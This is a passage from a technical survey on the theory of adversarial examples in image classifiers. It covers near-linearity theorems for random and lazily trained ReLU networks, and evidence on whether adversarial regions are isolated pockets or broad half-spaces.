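‖∇N(x₀) − ∇N(x₀ + v)‖ = o(‖∇N(x₀)‖)

The notation o(·) means "a vanishing fraction of", as d grows.

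Strictly, the definition applies to a family of ever larger networks. For a single network with 3,072 inputs, we can only measure the ratio of the two sides and judge whether it is small. The definition is also stronger than an attack requires, because it covers every direction and distances much longer than 1. The example above needed only a ratio of 1/4 over a short distance.

### The theorems for random networks

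*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the first theorem of this kind, for networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues (2021) extended it to wide two-layer networks (one hidden layer and an output) and showed that a single gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proved a theorem for deep networks, and *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2023) removed the upper limit on width. The newest result, in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026), covers convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image.

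| Theorem | Depth | Width | Activation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Any fixed number of layers | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | ReLU | Many tiny gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers | For ReLU, from a power of log d up to about exp(d^0.24); for smooth activations, from a constant up to any subexponential width | ReLU or smooth | One gradient step |
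| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed number of layers | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Any fixed number of layers | Every width grows with d, with no upper limit | Almost any continuous function | One gradient step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Any fixed number of layers | The number of channels may not increase much from layer to layer | Twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU | One gradient step |

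In each case the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, and the theorem holds with high probability for any one input chosen before the weights are drawn. The perturbation's length is about ‖x‖/√d, as it is for the linear function, apart from factors that grow slowly or depend on the depth.

### Why the gradient barely changes

Bubeck and colleagues' two-layer network shows the mechanism most clearly. It has k hidden neurons and computes

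f(x) = (1/√k) · Σⱼ aⱼ ψ(wⱼ · x)

where ψ is the activation function, each aⱼ is +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and each wⱼ is a random weight vector like the w above. Its gradient is

∇f(x) = (1/√k) · Σⱼ aⱼ ψ′(wⱼ · x) wⱼ

The input x appears in this formula only inside the slopes ψ′(wⱼ · x). Moving x by a perturbation δ of length 1 changes the input to neuron j by wⱼ · δ. The neuron's input is about 1 in size, but this change is only about 1/√d, because wⱼ is nearly perpendicular to δ as well. With a smooth activation, every slope therefore stays almost the same. Over a distance R, the gradient changes by about R/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

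A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, so this argument fails for any neuron that switches, but few neurons switch. For a fixed δ of length 1 at right angles to x, the chance that a given neuron switches is the angle between x and x + δ divided by π, which is about 0.6% when d = 3,072. In a network with 100,000 hidden neurons, about 570 would switch, so the straight path from x to x + δ would cross about that many borders between linear regions. The switching neurons have random signs and directions, so their effects mostly cancel, and the whole gradient changes by only about 11% of its length. A random network can therefore have many kinks at the scale of an attack and still be close to linear.

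This calculation is for one δ chosen in advance, but an attacker chooses δ after seeing the weights, so the proof must cover every δ within the attack distance. Bubeck and colleagues place a fine grid of points in the ball around x. They show that a large gradient change at any one grid point is so unlikely that it probably happens at none of them, and then bound how much the gradient can vary between neighbouring points. The result has an upper limit on width because wider networks need a finer grid. For smooth activations, Bubeck and colleagues suspected that a better argument could remove this limit.

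In a deep network, a neuron that switches in an early layer also affects all later layers. Bartlett and colleagues handle this by writing the difference between the gradients at two inputs as a sum with one term per layer, where each term involves only the neurons in that layer that switch between the two inputs. They then show that a small ball around x stays fairly small as it passes through the network, so few neurons switch in any layer. The narrowest layer so far matters for the proof because it limits the dimension of the ball's image. After a layer with 100 neurons, for example, the image has at most 100 dimensions, however many the input had, and a much coarser grid can cover it.

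### How large the networks must be

These theorems apply to very large networks, sometimes far larger than anyone could build. Bartlett and colleagues' proof assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) neurons, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. Even with one hidden layer, C = 1 and d_max = 3,072, this is about 10²¹⁷ neurons.

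Simulations suggest that the true threshold is much lower. Bubeck and colleagues created 100 random ReLU networks of each size and tested each on 100 random inputs. With one hidden layer and more than about 50 input dimensions and 50 neurons, a single gradient step flipped the output's sign every time. The same happened with up to six hidden layers, though deeper networks had to be larger. The step needed was about as long in large networks as in small ones.

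Depth limits this result, however. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network with at least d³ layers of suitable width is almost constant with probability at least 0.9. Its output varies by a fraction of about √(log d / d) over all inputs of length 1, so the output has the same sign for all of them and none is an adversarial example.

The theorem for convolutional networks has a different limitation. It requires the number of channels, which is how many numbers are stored at each position, to be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. This requirement also applies to the input, and a colour photograph has only three channels.

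### Vulnerability without near-linearity

Near-linearity is enough to guarantee adversarial examples, but three of the proofs manage with less.

Daniely and Schacham show only that the gradient stays long throughout a ball around x, but its direction may change as the attack proceeds. They use the fact that a random matrix from a wide layer to a much narrower one can produce every output direction, even after we delete a large share of its columns. Within the ball, too few strongly active neurons switch off to change this, so the gradient cannot become short. An attack that keeps following the gradient downhill therefore lowers the output at no less than a fixed rate until the output changes sign. This guarantee covers iterated attacks, even if their path bends many times.

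They also tried the attack on networks with two to eight layers and 100 neurons per hidden layer, trained to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. After rescaling, each image had length 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away.

Montanari and Wu prove a kind of linearity, but only along the line that a one-step attack follows. This line depends on the weights, so they cannot treat it as a direction chosen in advance. However, the output and gradient at x depend on only a few projections of each weight matrix. Given those projections, the rest of the matrix is as random as before, so they can redraw it without changing the output or gradient at x. They can then calculate the output at the end of the step, and it falls by the amount expected from the gradient at x.

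A one-step attack therefore does not require the network to be nearly linear in every direction. The function could be quite irregular elsewhere in the ball, although Montanari and Wu do not show that it is. Their theorem also shows that networks of exponential width are not more robust, a possibility the earlier upper limits had left open.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) does not use the gradient in its proof. The first layer of a random network has no preferred direction, so rotating the input does not change the probability of any outcome. If the activation is odd, meaning ψ(−t) = −ψ(t), then f(−x) = −f(x), so f is positive on half of the rotated versions of x and negative on the other half. By concentration of measure, nearly every rotated version is close to one where f has the opposite sign. This argument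 works for any fixed image because the randomness is in the weights. The similar argument in the last section fails for real images because they are not spread widely enough through input space.

For odd activations, Daniely's theorem allows any number of later layers, of any width, so the function they compute could be extremely irregular. But the proof gives no way to find the adversarial example, and the guaranteed distance shrinks only as the number of input channels grows, so the theorem is of little use for ordinary photographs.

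So near-linearity better explains why adversarial examples are easy to find than why they exist. Montanari and Wu make a similar point about very deep random networks. If such a network's output is positive on a substantial share of inputs and negative on another substantial share, it must have adversarial examples. But the network's function becomes rougher with depth, so a single gradient step is probably less likely to find them.

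### Networks that stay close to their random start

The theorems apply to networks with random weights, so they describe a network before training. One way to extend them to trained networks is to assume that training barely changes the weights. Theorists call this lazy training and study it because they can prove that such networks learn and generalise.

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that lazy training leaves two-layer ReLU networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. Their result covers every network in which each of the m hidden neurons has a weight vector within C₀/√m of its starting value, for some constant C₀. With high probability over the starting weights, one gradient step of relative length about 1/√d, where d is the input dimension, flips the output of every such network at a given input. This holds however the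 weights were trained, so even adversarial training cannot help unless it moves the weights further. For any data on the unit sphere, at least 90% of inputs are either misclassified or have an adversarial example within this distance.

For a network with d inputs, the theorem requires a width of at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, no width satisfies both until d reaches about three million, 20 times the number of inputs in a usual ImageNet photograph. Wang and colleagues found in experiments that robust accuracy rose when they let the weights move further from their starting values, so the result may not carry over to networks whose weights change a lot in training. In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) trace some of the vulnerability of lazily trained networks to badly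 scaled random starting weights.

### Data that lie in a linear subspace

Some weights can keep their random initial values even when training changes the others a lot. For example, a corner pixel might be black (value 0) in every training image. The weights attached to it then don't affect the training loss, so gradient descent never changes them, but an attacker can still brighten the pixel.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) generalised this in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They assume that all the data lie in a linear subspace P of input space, such as a plane through the origin in three dimensions. In a two-layer network, each training example changes a neuron's weight vector by a multiple of that example. All the examples lie in P, so every change does too. The component of the weight vector perpendicular to P therefore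 keeps its random starting value, however long training lasts and however many examples there are.

Let q be the number of dimensions outside P, m the number of hidden neurons and k the number active at an input x₀ in P. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi proved that, with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−q/16), the component of the gradient perpendicular to P has a length of at least

√(kq / 2md)

If half the neurons are active and nearly all the dimensions lie outside P, this is about 0.5. Training effectively stops once the margin reaches about log² d, so outputs stay modest at the training points with the smallest margin. This suggests that the distance from those points to the boundary is much smaller than their length, √d.

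A second theorem constructs the perturbation, because a large gradient at one point does not prove that the boundary is close. The perturbation's direction is the sum of the leftover random weights of the neurons that push the output towards the other class, minus the same sum for the neurons that push it towards the current class. The proof treats the neurons one by one and does not assume that the gradient stays constant. The perturbation is the same for every input except for its sign and length.

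The second theorem applies only to very small networks, because it requires q to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). With d = 3,072 inputs and q = 3,000 dimensions outside P, the network can have at most m = 8 hidden neurons.

These leftover weights are another possible cause of the boundary tilting described in the last section. Tanay and Griffin attributed tilting to overfitting, but here it comes from weights that training never changed. L2 regularisation helps in both cases, here by shrinking the leftover weights. Starting with smaller random weights also makes the network more robust.

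### A proof of near-linearity after training

In 2024, Melamed and colleagues used the same setting to prove a restricted form of mesoscopic local linearity. Their theorem compares the gradient at a point x in P with the gradient at x + v, where v is perpendicular to P and has length at most R. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the perpendicular component of the gradient changes by no more than

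20LR · ( √(log(m/δ) / q) + log(1/δ) / m )

where L limits how fast the activation's slope can change. A companion theorem shows that this component has a length of at least about β, where β is the smallest slope of the activation. If q grows in proportion to d, m grows at least as fast as q, and R is a vanishing fraction of √q, the change becomes negligible compared with the gradient.

This result is about a trained network, but it needs several assumptions:

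- The network has two layers, and training changes only the first.
- The data lie exactly in a linear subspace, with many dimensions outside it.
- The activation is smooth and has a slope of at least β > 0 everywhere. A smoothed leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, qualifies. ReLU does not.
- Both the perturbation and the part of the gradient in question are perpendicular to the data.

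The bound is also loose at realistic sizes. With L = 1, R = 1, δ = 0.01 and q = m = 3,000, it allows the gradient to change by about 1.3, which is more than the gradient's guaranteed length if β is at most 1.

The proofs assume that the data have no variance in some directions, which is only approximately true of real images. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi report that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 images, and 216 directions for 95%. The other 2,856 directions account for the remaining 5%. Even this small variance violates the assumption, because training can change the weights in any direction in which the data vary.

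### What remains unproved

Nobody has proved that a deep ReLU network is nearly linear at the mesoscopic scale after all its layers have been trained on realistic data. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks that are nearly linear at random initialization remain so after training, and Melamed and colleagues left deeper networks to future work.

Even two-layer ReLU networks are harder to analyze after training. The proofs for random networks count how many neurons switch on or off, which relies on the weights being independent of the input. Training makes the weights depend on the data, so an unusually large number of neurons could be close to switching at the inputs that matter. A ReLU's slope can also be zero, so the proof no longer guarantees that the gradient is long. Melamed and colleagues expect that stronger assumptions about the data, or many more neurons than training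 examples, would avoid both problems.

A proof that trained networks are vulnerable need not involve linearity. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) showed that, for some kinds of data, training a two-layer ReLU network leads to a vulnerable solution even though robust ones exist. In the proof, this happens because gradient methods tend to maximise the margin on the training data.

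Any general theorem would also have to restrict how the network was trained, because some training methods produce networks that resist one-step attacks but not iterated ones, and such networks cannot be nearly linear. The only way to find out whether a particular network is nearly linear is to measure it.

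## Are adversarial examples isolated points or broad regions?

When Szegedy and colleagues first described adversarial examples, they had to explain why their attack found one very close to every image they tried, when random noise hardly ever produced one. On one network with two hidden layers, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (with brightness running from 0 to 1) made the network misclassify every training digit, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors.

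To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues compared their "pockets" of error to the rational numbers, the numbers we can write as fractions. The rationals are dense, meaning that every real number has rationals arbitrarily close to it. Yet a number drawn at random from an interval has zero probability of being rational. If adversarial examples were like this, they would be near every image but would never turn up in a test set.

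Tanay and Griffin turned the analogy into a toy classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative. It is right about every irrational number and wrong about every rational one. It makes no mistakes on randomly drawn numbers, but misclassified numbers lie arbitrarily close to each one. Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had explained why a deep network would learn such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed to the high non-linearity of deep networks but had not described how it would create the pockets.

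### What continuity rules out

Taken literally, the analogy cannot be right for the networks in this debate. Suppose the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, and an adversarial example has a margin of −m. Moving a distance r from that point raises the margin by at most L · r, so the margin stays negative as long as

r < m / L

Every adversarial example with a negative margin is therefore the centre of a ball of other errors, so the adversarial set cannot resemble the rationals, which contain no interval. It also cannot be dense, because by the same argument an image with a positive margin M has no errors within a distance of M / L.

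A ReLU network always has such an L. Each weight matrix stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, and a ReLU never stretches them, so the product of the factors limits how fast the logits can change.

The balls could still be tiny, though. The product of the factors is usually far larger than the network's actual slopes, so m / L is very small. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary also leaves m close to zero. In 3,072 dimensions, halving a ball's radius divides its volume by 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, so random sampling would practically never hit a small pocket. Continuity rules out a set like the rational numbers, but it doesn't determine how far the regions of error extend.

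### Why noise rarely finds an error

Random noise can miss even a region of error that fills half of input space, so its failure to cause errors is not evidence that these regions are small. Random changes mostly cancel along any one direction. In the experiment with digits, the adversarial changes had a Euclidean length of about 0.058 × √784, or 1.6. The noise was longer, at about 2.8, but it typically moved the image by only 0.1 in any single direction, so it would essentially never cross a flat boundary 1.6 away.

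Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, made this comparison exact. If the boundary is flat and a share μ of noisy copies are errors, the distance to the boundary is

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the original, more than 20 times as far.

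For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. They tested ordinary networks, networks trained with noise and an adversarially trained network, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most images, the distance was close to what σ would predict if the boundary were flat. The adversarially trained network deviated most from this prediction, with errors further away than predicted.

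They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which limits how far a typical noisy copy can be from an error. If a share μ of noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. The typical distance reaches this limit when the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If the same share of errors were scattered across many pockets, a typical noisy copy would be closer to an error. In the five networks they tested, the distances PGD found were close to the limit. However, PGD can miss errors, so this is weaker evidence against pockets too small for PGD to find by following the gradient.

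### Following one direction

Moving an image of a handwritten 4 along its FGSM direction shows more directly how far the errors extend. The maxout network classified the image correctly only in a short interval around the original, and misclassified it over long unbroken stretches beyond that. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples fill broad regions, because a perturbation only needs to be large enough and have a positive dot product with the gradient.

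The trace covers one image and one network. At its far ends, the inputs no longer look like digits, so a wrong answer there is not an adversarial example. A line also can't show how wide the region of errors is in other directions, so the region could be long and thin.

One way to measure the width of an adversarial region is to count the mutually perpendicular perturbations that fool a network at the same image. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports such a search on 500 images, with at most 100 directions per image. For Inception v3, an ordinary ImageNet network, it found more than 50 such directions for 30% of the images. The adversarial regions around those images therefore extend in many directions, but a flat boundary could produce this result. If a flat boundary is a distance d away and perturbations have length ε, a direction works when the cosine of its angle with the gradient is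 at least d/ε. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so up to (ε/d)² of them can work. Fifty directions therefore require a perturbation about seven times as long as the distance to the boundary.

A region with this many directions may still be a tiny part of input space, and *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes adversarial examples as occupying a negligible fraction of it.

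### Adding noise to adversarial images

In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) added noise to adversarial images rather than to the originals. If an adversarial image lies in a small, isolated region, a little noise should be enough to make it lose its adversarial label. They tested logistic regression and a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet. For each model, they made 125 adversarial images, each aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label. They drew 100 noisy copies at each noise level, with 1/32 to 32 times the variance of the adversarial perturbation, and recorded whether each copy had the original label, the adversarial label or some other one.

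Noise had to be considerably stronger than the perturbation to remove the adversarial label completely, especially for OverFeat. The original images were even more stable. The persistence of the adversarial label is good evidence against small round pockets. If a pocket had a radius shorter than the perturbation, noise as long as the perturbation would have carried nearly every copy out of it.

It is much weaker evidence that the regions are thick in every direction. OverFeat has 146,523 inputs, so random noise of the same length as the perturbation typically moves the image by only about 1/383 of that length in any given direction. A slab whose thickness is 2% of the perturbation's length would contain nearly all the noisy copies of an image at its centre.

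The averages also hide large differences between images. For OverFeat, when the noise was as strong as the perturbation, usually either all 100 copies kept the label of the starting image or none did. With a single flat boundary and noise centred on zero, at least half of the copies would keep their label at any noise level. The regions that lost every copy therefore probably have boundaries on several sides, although some of the losses may have occurred because the noise was not centred exactly on zero. On MNIST, the share of copies that kept their label varied more smoothly from image to image.

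Tabacof and Valle also tried noise drawn from the perturbation's own pixel values, which include more extreme changes than Gaussian noise does. At the same variance, it changed the labels of more ImageNet images than Gaussian noise did, but the choice of noise made little difference on MNIST.

### Church window plots

In 2016, David Warde-Farley and Goodfellow extended the trace to two dimensions. They took a flat slice through input space, centred on the original image, and coloured each point by the class the network predicted. Researchers call the results church window plots because they look like stained glass. According to *DeepAdversaries* (2021), the horizontal axis in the original method follows an adversarial direction, and the vertical axis is perpendicular to it.

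The wrong class typically fills one side of the window, with a nearly straight edge. Predictions change much less along the vertical axis. In the lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow (2016) contrasted these plots with slices in random directions, under the heading "Adversarial examples are not noise".

The choice of slice strongly affects the picture. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) uses four different random vertical axes for each adversarial direction, which guards against one unusual choice, but all four slices contain the adversarial direction. *DeepAdversaries* notes that the axes are rescaled for each image, which makes windows hard to compare across images.

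Ford and colleagues instead chose slices that passed through the original image, an error found by PGD and an error found by adding random noise. In their main examples, the two errors were in the same connected region, which looked like a half-space. The model classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle". From this rate, the flat-boundary formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is 0.246 from the photograph. PGD found one at 0.189, while the noisy copies were about 31 away.

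The panda image also shows where the half-space picture may fail. An attack that could choose any wrong class found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away. If the "indri" region were also a half-space, about 38% of the noisy copies would fall in it.

In another test, they averaged many noisy copies of a single CIFAR-10 image, all of which the network had misclassified. Each copy was at a distance of about 2.8 from the original. Averaging cancelled most of the noise and left an image only 0.33 away, which the network still misclassified. We would expect this if the errors all lie on the same side of one boundary, but not if they lie in scattered pockets.

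In the same test, PGD found a misclassified input 0.12 from the original, and the network gave the wrong class a probability of 61%. Moving another 0.07 in the same direction raised this probability to 99%, so the attack had stopped at the edge of a larger region of misclassified inputs.

When Ford and colleagues instead drew a slice for the same network and image through the original and two errors found with noise, the boundary seemed to stay well away from the original, because the slice missed the direction in which the boundary is close. Two regions that look separate in a slice may also join up outside it, so church windows cannot prove that errors are isolated. They can prove that two errors are connected, because a path within the slice is also a path in the full input space.

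### The argument from tiny regions

In *Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Lin, Ahmadi and Jiang (2019) stated the boldest version of the opposite view. They started from the number of linear regions in a ReLU network. A single layer of 1,000 neurons can divide a 200-dimensional input space into more than 10²⁰⁰ regions, and almost none of them contain a training example.

Lin and colleagues argued that the linear function in an empty region "may be arbitrary", because it has no effect on the training loss. Each region is so small that a natural image almost never lands in it, but the regions are everywhere, so an attacker can always find one nearby. Lin and colleagues called these regions "the fundamental reason" for adversarial examples. This would be the mechanism that Tanay and Griffin had asked for.

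The argument's weak point is its use of the word "arbitrary". Lin and colleagues themselves define the network's function as continuous, so the linear functions on neighbouring regions must agree wherever the regions meet. If only one ReLU switches at a border, the gradients of the two functions can therefore differ only in the direction perpendicular to that border.

This greatly limits how much the margin can change within a tiny region. If a region is 0.001 wide and the margin at its edge is 1, the margin can reach zero inside it only if the slope there is at least 1,000. All regions share the same weight matrices and differ only in which neurons are active, so the limit L applies even to regions without training examples. Lin and colleagues concede that the regions' functions are "not totally independent".

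The change in the output over a path is the average slope along it times its length. If the slope never exceeds L, the change cannot exceed L times the length, whether the path crosses ten borders between linear regions or a million. This counts against the claim that the change grows with the number of borders a perturbation crosses. For example, a million straight pieces of equal width can approximate the curve y = t² between 0 and 1 without ever differing from it by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

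As experimental support, Lin and colleagues replaced the network's output at an image with its average over nearby points, taken at equal distances in opposite directions. They report that on ImageNet this corrected over 95% of adversarial examples from four attacks and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%. Averaging would not have changed the logits if they had been exactly linear over that neighbourhood. The result is therefore evidence of non-linearity near adversarial examples, but a smoothly curved boundary could produce it as easily as tiny regions could.

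### Perceptual manifolds

Most of these measurements concern errors near a natural image. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues asked how much of the whole input space a network assigns to each class. They defined a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. The manifold for "cat" contains every image that the network classifies as a cat with that probability, including images that look like static to a person.

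To sample this set, they started with an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly moved it along the gradient that raises the probability of the class, clipping values to the range from 0 to 1 after each step. They stopped when the probability passed 0.9, and repeated this to collect up to a million samples.

They estimated the dimension of each set of samples in two ways. The first, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

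(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is k. The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are almost equal in a high-dimensional set. With too few samples, this method underestimates the dimension. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

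| Network or images | Dimensions of input space | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| Natural ImageNet images of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | not given |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not given |

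The ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, and got a participation ratio above 135,000 for ordinary descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom". The ratio was about the same for a string of random letters.

Their explanation for adversarial examples is that a set with so many dimensions fills nearly all of input space, so every image is close to it. They illustrated this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

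(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random points has a variance of 1/6 along each dimension. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, nothing reduces this difference, which gives the first term. Within the other d directions, the point is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first R of that.

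In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. That is a distance of about 7, still four times the longest perturbation the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows. The ellipsoid reproduces the trend but not the short distances of real attacks.

Salvatore and colleagues then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies (the share of images classified correctly under attack) from 0% to over 70%. As predicted, more robust networks had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and those manifolds were further from random noise. The squared distance from the starting noise was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and approached zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter and correlated with the distances from noise. A smaller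 set of ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

Samples from nearly all the manifolds looked like noise, except for some from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and the manifolds for those classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

### Does a wide spread mean a thick, connected region?

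The participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread, which here depends largely on their starting points. Every sample begins as uniform noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. Ordinary networks assign high confidence after only small changes to this noise, so the final samples will have nearly the same participation ratio as the noise itself.

We can check this against the formula. A million images of pure noise, with no network involved, have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because a finite sample never varies exactly equally in every direction. For a million noise images of ImageNet size, the ratio is about 130,800. Both almost exactly match the figures for the ordinary networks.

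So the high dimension adds little to the finding that inputs with confident wrong answers lie close to almost any noise image. We also can't infer the region's shape from it, because a half-space would give a participation ratio close to 3,072, and so would millions of separate pockets scattered evenly through the cube.

The figures for robust networks are more informative, because those samples moved far from their starting points and lost most of their original variation. But the distance they moved also suggests another reason why dimension and robustness go together. If the nearest confident "cat" is far away, the gradient has to change the noise a lot, and it may push every sample towards the same few patterns. Low dimension could then be a result of the long distance instead of its cause. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to lower the dimension, so comparing them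 cannot show which explanation is right.

The continuity argument gives a better guarantee of thickness. If a class has a probability above 0.9, its logit exceeds every other by at least ln 9, or about 2.2, so the network predicts the same class everywhere within a distance of 2.2 / L of each sample. Except on the faces of the cube, the perceptual manifold also contains a small ball around each of its points, so strictly speaking it has all 3,072 dimensions in every network, robust or not. An estimate of 250 dimensions means that the manifold extends much further in some directions than in others, not that it has zero thickness in the rest.

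Showing that the region is connected requires a different experiment, which looks for a path between two samples that never leaves the class. Salvatore and colleagues did not run this experiment, but they cite a 2018 study by Fawzi and colleagues that describes the regions of trained networks as connected but not convex. In such a region, any two images can be joined by a path along which the predicted label never changes, but the straight line between them may pass through other classes.

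## How straight is a trained network between an image and its adversarial example?

Researchers have measured straightness by counting the linear regions between an image and its adversarial example, tracking how much the input gradient changes along the path, and comparing the network's output with a linear extrapolation from the image. A network can look straight by one of these measures but not by another.

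Over a perturbation δ, an output f changes by

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ḡ · δ

where ḡ is the average gradient along the line from x to x + δ. A straight-line forecast uses the gradient at x in place of ḡ. If the whole line lies in one linear region, the two are equal and the forecast is exact. But a line can also cross thousands of regions whose gradients hardly differ, and the forecast will still be good.

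The forecast can stay accurate even when the gradient changes a lot, because only the gradient's component along δ affects the output. In 3,072 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/55 of its length along any given line. So if a gradient of length 1 gains a random component of length 2.5, the slope along δ typically changes by only about 0.045.

### Counting the regions along a line

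Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, introduced an algorithm called EXACTLINE, which finds every border between linear regions on a chosen line segment. It works through the network layer by layer. Multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant keeps a straight segment straight, so these layers add no borders. A ReLU layer adds a border wherever one of its inputs passes through zero. If an input has the value q at the start of the segment and r at the end, with opposite signs, this happens at the fraction

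q / (q − r)

of the way along. In their toy example, a loan-approval network with two ReLU units, one unit's input rises from −1 to 2 along the segment while the other's falls from 4 to −2. The borders are therefore at one third and two thirds of the way, and they cut the segment into three pieces. The algorithm then treats each piece as a new segment for the next layer.

Restricting the calculation to a line keeps it manageable. With l ReLU layers of d units each, the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to dˡ, while for methods that cover the whole input space it can be exponential in d. EXACTLINE often took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units, but over an hour on large ImageNet networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested adversarial examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

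Sotoudeh and Thakur divided the number of pieces by the length of the line to get a density of regions. For one photograph of a bird, the density was 213 towards the FGSM example and 129 in a random direction. The table shows the medians over many images. DiffAI trains a network on computed bounds that cover its outputs for all inputs near each training image.

| Densities compared | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
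|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network: FGSM line ÷ random line | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| FGSM lines: ordinary network ÷ DiffAI network | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| FGSM lines: ordinary network ÷ PGD-trained network | 0.88 | 1.48 |

The path to an FGSM example therefore usually crosses more regions than a random path of the same length. This pattern is much more consistent on CIFAR-10, where the lower quartile of the ratio is 1.60, than on MNIST, where it is 0.99.

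Sotoudeh and Thakur also reported that robustly trained networks have up to five times fewer regions. This figure matches the upper quartile for DiffAI on CIFAR-10 (4.94), but the typical reduction is closer to threefold. Adversarial training with PGD had a smaller effect on CIFAR-10, and the PGD-trained MNIST network had slightly more regions than the ordinary one. A low density of regions is therefore not a reliable sign of robustness.

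### Did these measurements falsify the linear explanation?

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation requires only that the slope stay roughly the same between an image and its adversarial example. Sotoudeh and Thakur took its fundamental assumption to be that the two lie in the same linear region, and concluded that they had falsified it. A single border on the line between the two would refute the explanation if it required this. But in the random two-layer networks described earlier, a line the length of an attack can cross hundreds of borders while the gradient changes by about a tenth.

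Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that their version of the assumption was stronger than necessary, so they ran a second test. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece of the FGSM line, giving longer pieces more weight. The mean discrepancy was above 250%. This is much stronger evidence than the number of regions, and it rules out local linearity in the strict sense.

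The average discrepancy doesn't measure how far the outputs departed from a straight line, because it includes changes at right angles to the path. A few images with starting gradients close to zero can also make an average of percentages very large. The lines in this test led to FGSM examples that the network misclassified, so the starting gradient was accurate enough for an attack on these images.

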